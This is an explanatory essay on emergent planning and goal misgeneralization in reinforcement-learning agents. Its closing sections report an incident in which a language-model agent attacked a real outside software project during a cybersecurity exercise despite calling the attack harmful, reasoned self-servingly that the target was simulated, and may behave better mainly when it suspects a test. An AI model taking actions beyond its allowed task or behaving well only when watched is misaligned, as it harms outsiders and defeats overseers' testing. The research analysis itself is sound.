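In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small maze until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban well although nobody gave it a world model or a planner. The agent is a network that keeps a memory for every square of the maze and updates all of these memories three times before each move.

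The researchers trained linear probes on the agent's memory of each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Combined across squares, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the agent was still improving its plan.

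To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

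| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random control | Route of a box | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is stronger evidence than steering a video network until a probe's reading changes, because success was measured by what the agent did over the whole level. The agent also had to work out most of the long route itself. The random controls varied widely, and the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, but the difference is too large for either to explain.

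The agent therefore predicts what its actions will do to the boxes and uses those predictions to choose its moves. It is less clear whether it simulates. A simulator would represent the board after one move, then after two, and so on. This agent instead seems to extend and correct several routes at once, working from both ends, so its internal states are successive drafts of a plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces plan-building in a Sokoban agent of the same type to the network's convolutional kernels, which are small sets of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. Repeating local rules across the board, such as extending a route by one square, can produce a search that works on mazes the agent has never seen.

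Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent forming plans in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear. But its goal was always to put boxes on targets, so these experiments don't show that it could use what it had learned about boxes for any other goal.

### Games with no instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a much broader test made up of small visual games. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to find out by playing how each one works and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but the leading AI models scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026.

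That figure is not a share of the games won. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that investigates unfamiliar environments by writing programs, explains the scoring. Each completed level earns

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number in a baseline from people playing for the first time. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the agent completed. An agent that finished every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%. One that needed 19% more actions than the baseline on every level would score about 70%. At the other end, an agent that completed only the first of five levels, with three times the human number of actions, would score 0.7%. Some of the models that scored below 1% in March may therefore have learned something about the games.

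The scoring also limits how an agent can succeed. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview of the test that ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, so it could make a lot of progress through extensive exploration. For example, an agent can use a graph of the states it has visited to return to a useful one without predicting the result of any move it hasn't tried. Under the later scoring, an agent that takes 100 times as many actions as a person earns 0.01% for the level.

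A high score would therefore be good evidence that a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from limited experience and use them efficiently. Trying everything, or relying on rules specific to games it already knew, would not be enough. But the model might reach that score by imagining the consequences of each move, by writing a program that calculates them, or by using general heuristics such as "try each control once" and "repeat whatever made progress".

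The theorem about general agents doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies to agents that can achieve many different goals in one environment, while a player of these games needs to achieve only the goal of each level. A model could win with accurate knowledge of only a few useful moves. Researchers could test this by stopping a model after it has finished a game and giving it new goals in the same game, including some that require moves it had no reason to make before. Success without further exploration would show that it had learned more about the game than it needed to win. To find out whether it uses that knowledge to simulate moves step by step, researchers would still have to look inside the model, as with the Sokoban agent, or change its record of the current state and see whether its later moves change to match. A player also has to infer the goal, so it could learn exactly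 how a game works and still pursue the wrong outcome.

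## Which goal an agent pursues in a new situation

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that goal misgeneralization can lead an agent to pursue the wrong outcome even when the reward is correct. This makes it a separate problem from designers rewarding the wrong thing.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. It trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

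In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right, choosing at random, got it in 55.50%. So the agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance. Armstrong and colleagues think the extra 3.6 percentage points may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin in view behind it.

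The coin may have attracted the agent slightly, though. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could hit only by accident. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end of a level missed visible coins less often than this.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and a higher percentage helped more. The original 100,000 training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

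*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had information about its failure and did not use it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, gaining points for a correct visit and losing them for a wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following and losing points, although its past rewards were among its inputs, and it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which hurt its score much less. In training, the agent had never met a partner that was wrong, so it had no need to learn that losing points is a reason to stop following.

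These early experiments showed that goal misgeneralization happens, but did little to help predict which goal an agent will learn. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, matching colour instead of shape. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape, so agents do not always favour colour. But those agents chose consistently, which suggests that researchers may be able to measure what an agent will prefer in new situations, even if they can't yet predict it from the training data alone.

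### Why CoinRun fits both accounts

The agent would go past the coin whether it had a stored goal, "reach the end", or followed triggered rules such as "move right" and "jump at obstacles". Langosco and colleagues ruled out one version of the stored goal, reaching the wall at the end of the level, by letting the agent walk through that wall. An agent with this goal should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where it got that far, it kept going right. It could still have had a stored goal of getting as far right as possible.

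The same experiment showed that the agent's actions did not match its estimates of value. The network had two outputs, an "actor" that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated future reward and helped to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was present. An agent that used these estimates to choose its actions would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it. The mismatch was possible because the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates when it acts, so finding a stored value in a network is not enough to show what the network will pursue.

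A related game gives some evidence for triggered rules. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had. An agent that wanted as many keys as possible and understood the display would have no reason to do this. A rule such as "head for anything that looks like a key" would explain it, but so would a stored goal combined with a misunderstanding of the display.

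The formal definitions of goal misgeneralization don't settle whether an agent has a goal inside its network or follows fixed rules. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path is more probable if it was trying to reach a goal or if it was giving fixed responses to the square in front of it. In a test on computer-generated paths in a grid, their method gave a path to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave 0.07 to a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. But a list of rules such as "in the third column, go up" could also produce the first path. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require a goal to exist anywhere inside the network.

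A blocked-route test would be more informative. Researchers could put a wall across a CoinRun level, too high to jump, with a way round that starts to the left. An agent that took the detour would need more than the rules "move right" and "jump at obstacles". If it just jumped at the wall, that would favour the explanation that it follows those rules, but only if the researchers had checked that it could follow a leftward path to a coin. The whole detour should also fit on the screen, because the network had no memory and saw one picture at a time. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Armstrong and colleagues report such a test. Letting the agent walk through the end wall is a different test, because it removes an obstacle without requiring a new route.

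### Cheese or the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internal workings of another network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

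The researchers studied 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A formula predicted the network's choice correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese in steps. The network's choice therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze.

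That alone doesn't rule out a single stored objective. Suppose an agent values the cheese and the corner at 10 each, and every step reduces a reward's value by 10%. If the cheese is 5 steps away and the corner 12, the cheese is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9 and the corner 10 × 0.9¹² ≈ 2.8, so the agent goes to the cheese. If the distances are swapped, it goes to the corner, although it still values both at 10.

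But the network was also more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Cheese 15 steps away should be worth the same to this agent whether it lies just behind a wall or on the other side of the maze. Instead, the network behaved as if seeing the cheese nearby triggered the attraction. A planner that was bad at estimating route lengths might make the same mistake.

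Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. When they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

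Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value also partly redirected the network, which then often headed for the matching part of the maze. In small mazes without cheese, the probability of each correct step towards the chosen square averaged about 0.65. Changing all 11 channels raised this to 0.70. If the probability were 0.65 at every step, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013), though it could still reach the square less directly. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

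The researchers could separately weaken the network's attraction to the cheese and strengthen its attraction to the corner. They calculated the cheese's contribution by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Removing this contribution made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar contribution for the corner made it more likely to go there, and making both changes at once produced both effects. Adding more of the cheese's contribution did little to increase the attraction to the cheese, and subtracting the corner's did little to reduce the attraction to the corner.

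This is good evidence that the two attractions have partly separate mechanisms and compete for control, but weaker evidence that the network stores goals separately from what it perceives. The edited channels may only represent where the cheese is, since Mini and colleagues found that removing the cheese's contribution often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. In the formula for value, editing those channels would then change the state s but not the reward R. An edit that made the network avoid cheese whose position it still represented correctly would be better evidence of a stored goal.

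A blocked-route test would not work in these mazes because they contain no loops. There is only one route between any two squares, so blocking it leaves no alternative. Before running the test in mazes with loops, researchers would have to show that the network can navigate them.

### One learned objective or many influences

One of the two main theories about what kind of goals training produces comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. An optimizer searches through a set of options for those that do best by some objective. Training is an optimizer because it searches through the possible settings of a network. Most networks it produces, such as image classifiers, are not optimizers themselves. But training could produce a network that searches through possible plans and ranks them by an objective of its own,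 which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. They call the problem of matching its objective to the one used in training "inner alignment".

Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a different theory in 2022, called shard theory, mainly to explain human values. In this theory, rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them, producing "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. An agent that often found cheese in a corner might develop one attraction to nearby cheese and another to the corner, without ranking every possible outcome. Mini and colleagues' results fit this theory well, but Turner proposed and supervised their study, so similar results from researchers who favour the other theory would be useful.

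A defender of shard theory can argue that training rewards behaviour, and that an agent doesn't need a single objective to behave well. Goal misgeneralization doesn't require a single objective either. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both point out that it can happen without any search inside the network.

Someone who expects learned optimizers can reply that competing influences are inefficient. An agent that heads for the cheese, turns back towards the corner and then turns around again wastes time, so training on harder tasks might combine its influences into one consistent ranking. This seems plausible, but the ranking would only have to be consistent in the situations that came up in training. If it were consistent everywhere, the two theories would predict much the same behaviour.

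They differ most when a new situation separates things that went together in training.

| What is new | One learned objective | Context-triggered influences |
|---|---|---|
| The usual route is blocked | The agent looks for another way to the same outcome | It does so only if the active influence can use a map |
| Two familiar goals conflict | It makes the same trade-off whenever the outcomes and costs are the same | Its choice also depends on what is close or easy to notice |
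| The cues for a goal are missing | It pursues the goal anyway | It may drop the goal |
| A cue appears without its usual reward | It ignores the cue if it knows there is no reward | It may still respond |

The effect of straight-line distance in the maze and the attempts to collect keys from the display both fit the right-hand column better. But these networks were small and had no memory, and neither showed signs of planning several steps ahead, so the results are little evidence about agents that can plan that way.

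Agents that plan can also make mistakes that make them seem to have the wrong goal. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that generate a possible future state and try to reach it. Most of them accepted the states they generated as targets even when these were impossible to reach. Adding a separate component that learned to reject impossible targets improved several kinds of planning agent. An agent that moves towards an unexpected state may therefore have the right final goal but a bad plan for reaching it.

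### A shared world model with changing goals

An agent could also combine a reusable world model with context-triggered goals. It would use the same transition probabilities P everywhere, but its reward would depend on the context c:

R(s, a, c) = w₁(c)R₁(s, a) + w₂(c)R₂(s, a) + …

Each Rᵢ is something the agent has learned to seek or avoid, and wᵢ(c) is its weight in context c. Turner and Pope describe people in a similar way, with shards that can all draw on the same knowledge of the world.

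Suppose a cleaning robot gives 5 points to a clean floor and subtracts 8 for waking someone. When it can see a person asleep, it gives both considerations full weight, so vacuuming is worth 5 − 8 = −3 and it waits. If the person is behind a closed door, the weight on waking them falls to a quarter, because the robot learned to avoid waking people mostly in situations where it could see someone. Vacuuming is then worth 5 − 2 = 3, and the robot starts. Its world model still correctly predicts that the noise will wake the person, and the robot would say so if asked.

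This robot could answer new questions about the house, find its way round a blocked corridor, and plan as well as the Sokoban agent does. None of this would reveal the problem, because the fault is in the weights. A more accurate world model wouldn't fix it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about agents that plan with a mistaken reward model. Better predictions may make such an agent worse, because it plans more competently for the wrong goal.

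### An attack that the model called harmful

Some language-model agents have shown a gap between what they say and what they do, similar to the imaginary robot's. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software project run by someone unconnected to the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. In its first account, AISI also urged caution in interpreting the incident, partly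 because of how it had designed the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious case in a simulation. On long tasks, the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the target.

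With about four or more additions, the model said in most samples that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples (12%, though with so few samples the true rate could be about 3% to 31%). The instruction therefore changed the model's behaviour far more than the facts that justified the instruction.

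Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But the result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### Ignorance, indifference or disbelief

One explanation is that the model knew the attack was harmful but didn't use that knowledge when it acted, much as some people could catch the pendulum's ball but not draw its path. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In some runs, a model thought about the harm and gave up a plan to attack one target, but later attacked another. So thinking about harm made a difference at least some of the time,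 but a failure to think about it can't explain every attack.

The model may instead have had a different goal, such as finishing the exercise, and given little weight to anyone it might hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle, whereas the main reason stated by several other models was that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise.

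Another possibility is that the model didn't believe the target was real. Such doubt would not be absurd, since cybersecurity exercises often take place in simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after someone had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In the AISI replay, however, Mythos 5 described the target differently when given the added information but acted the same way. If it had simply rejected that information, its answers should have stayed the same too.

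Disbelief that a person is real would also have to be very strong to justify an attack by itself. If finishing the exercise earns 1 point and harming a real person loses 100, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance that the person is real is below 1%. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 described the online services it was using as real more often than as simulated. That is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that the person was simulated, although a belief about a service is not the same as a belief about a person.

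Järviniemi and colleagues prefer an explanation that combines a different goal with disbelief, which they call "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the target was real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. For example, it inferred that the target was an AI because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every one of these arguments supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, and so that it was acceptable to continue, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The model also became more likely to call the target simulated as it got further into the task, without better evidence.

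Two further experiments could help distinguish between these explanations. The researchers could ask the model about the harm just before it acts, leave its answer in the record, and let it continue. They could also train a probe to detect whether the model treats the target as real, strengthen that signal during the task, and see whether the attack stops.

| Explanation | After a question about harm | After strengthening the signal for "real" |
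|---|---|---|
| It doesn't use what it knows | It says the attack is harmful and stops | It continues |
| It has a different goal | It says the attack is harmful and continues | It continues |
| It doesn't believe the target is real | It says the target is simulated and continues | It stops |

In the first experiment, motivated reasoning would look like disbelief that the target is real. To detect it, researchers could give the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model without an exercise to finish. If that copy identifies the target as real, the task is probably distorting the original model's judgment. A devaluation test, for example telling the model halfway through that the protected data no longer counts, would show whether it was pursuing the data or just carrying on with a plan.

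Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The model's goals would then be context-triggered, with a concern about harm that is strong in conversation and weak during an exercise. But a single objective such as "do whatever the current task requires" could produce the same pattern, because the task is to answer correctly when the model is questioned and to get the data during the exercise. Asking the model about harm during the exercise, in the same format as its other work, would show whether the setting alone changes its answers.

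Newer Claude models attacked much less often in the 100 exercises. Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack on an outsider in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. They were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better goals. If a model is cautious because it suspects a test, it could behave well in every test it recognizes and still attack someone in a situation that looks like ordinary work.
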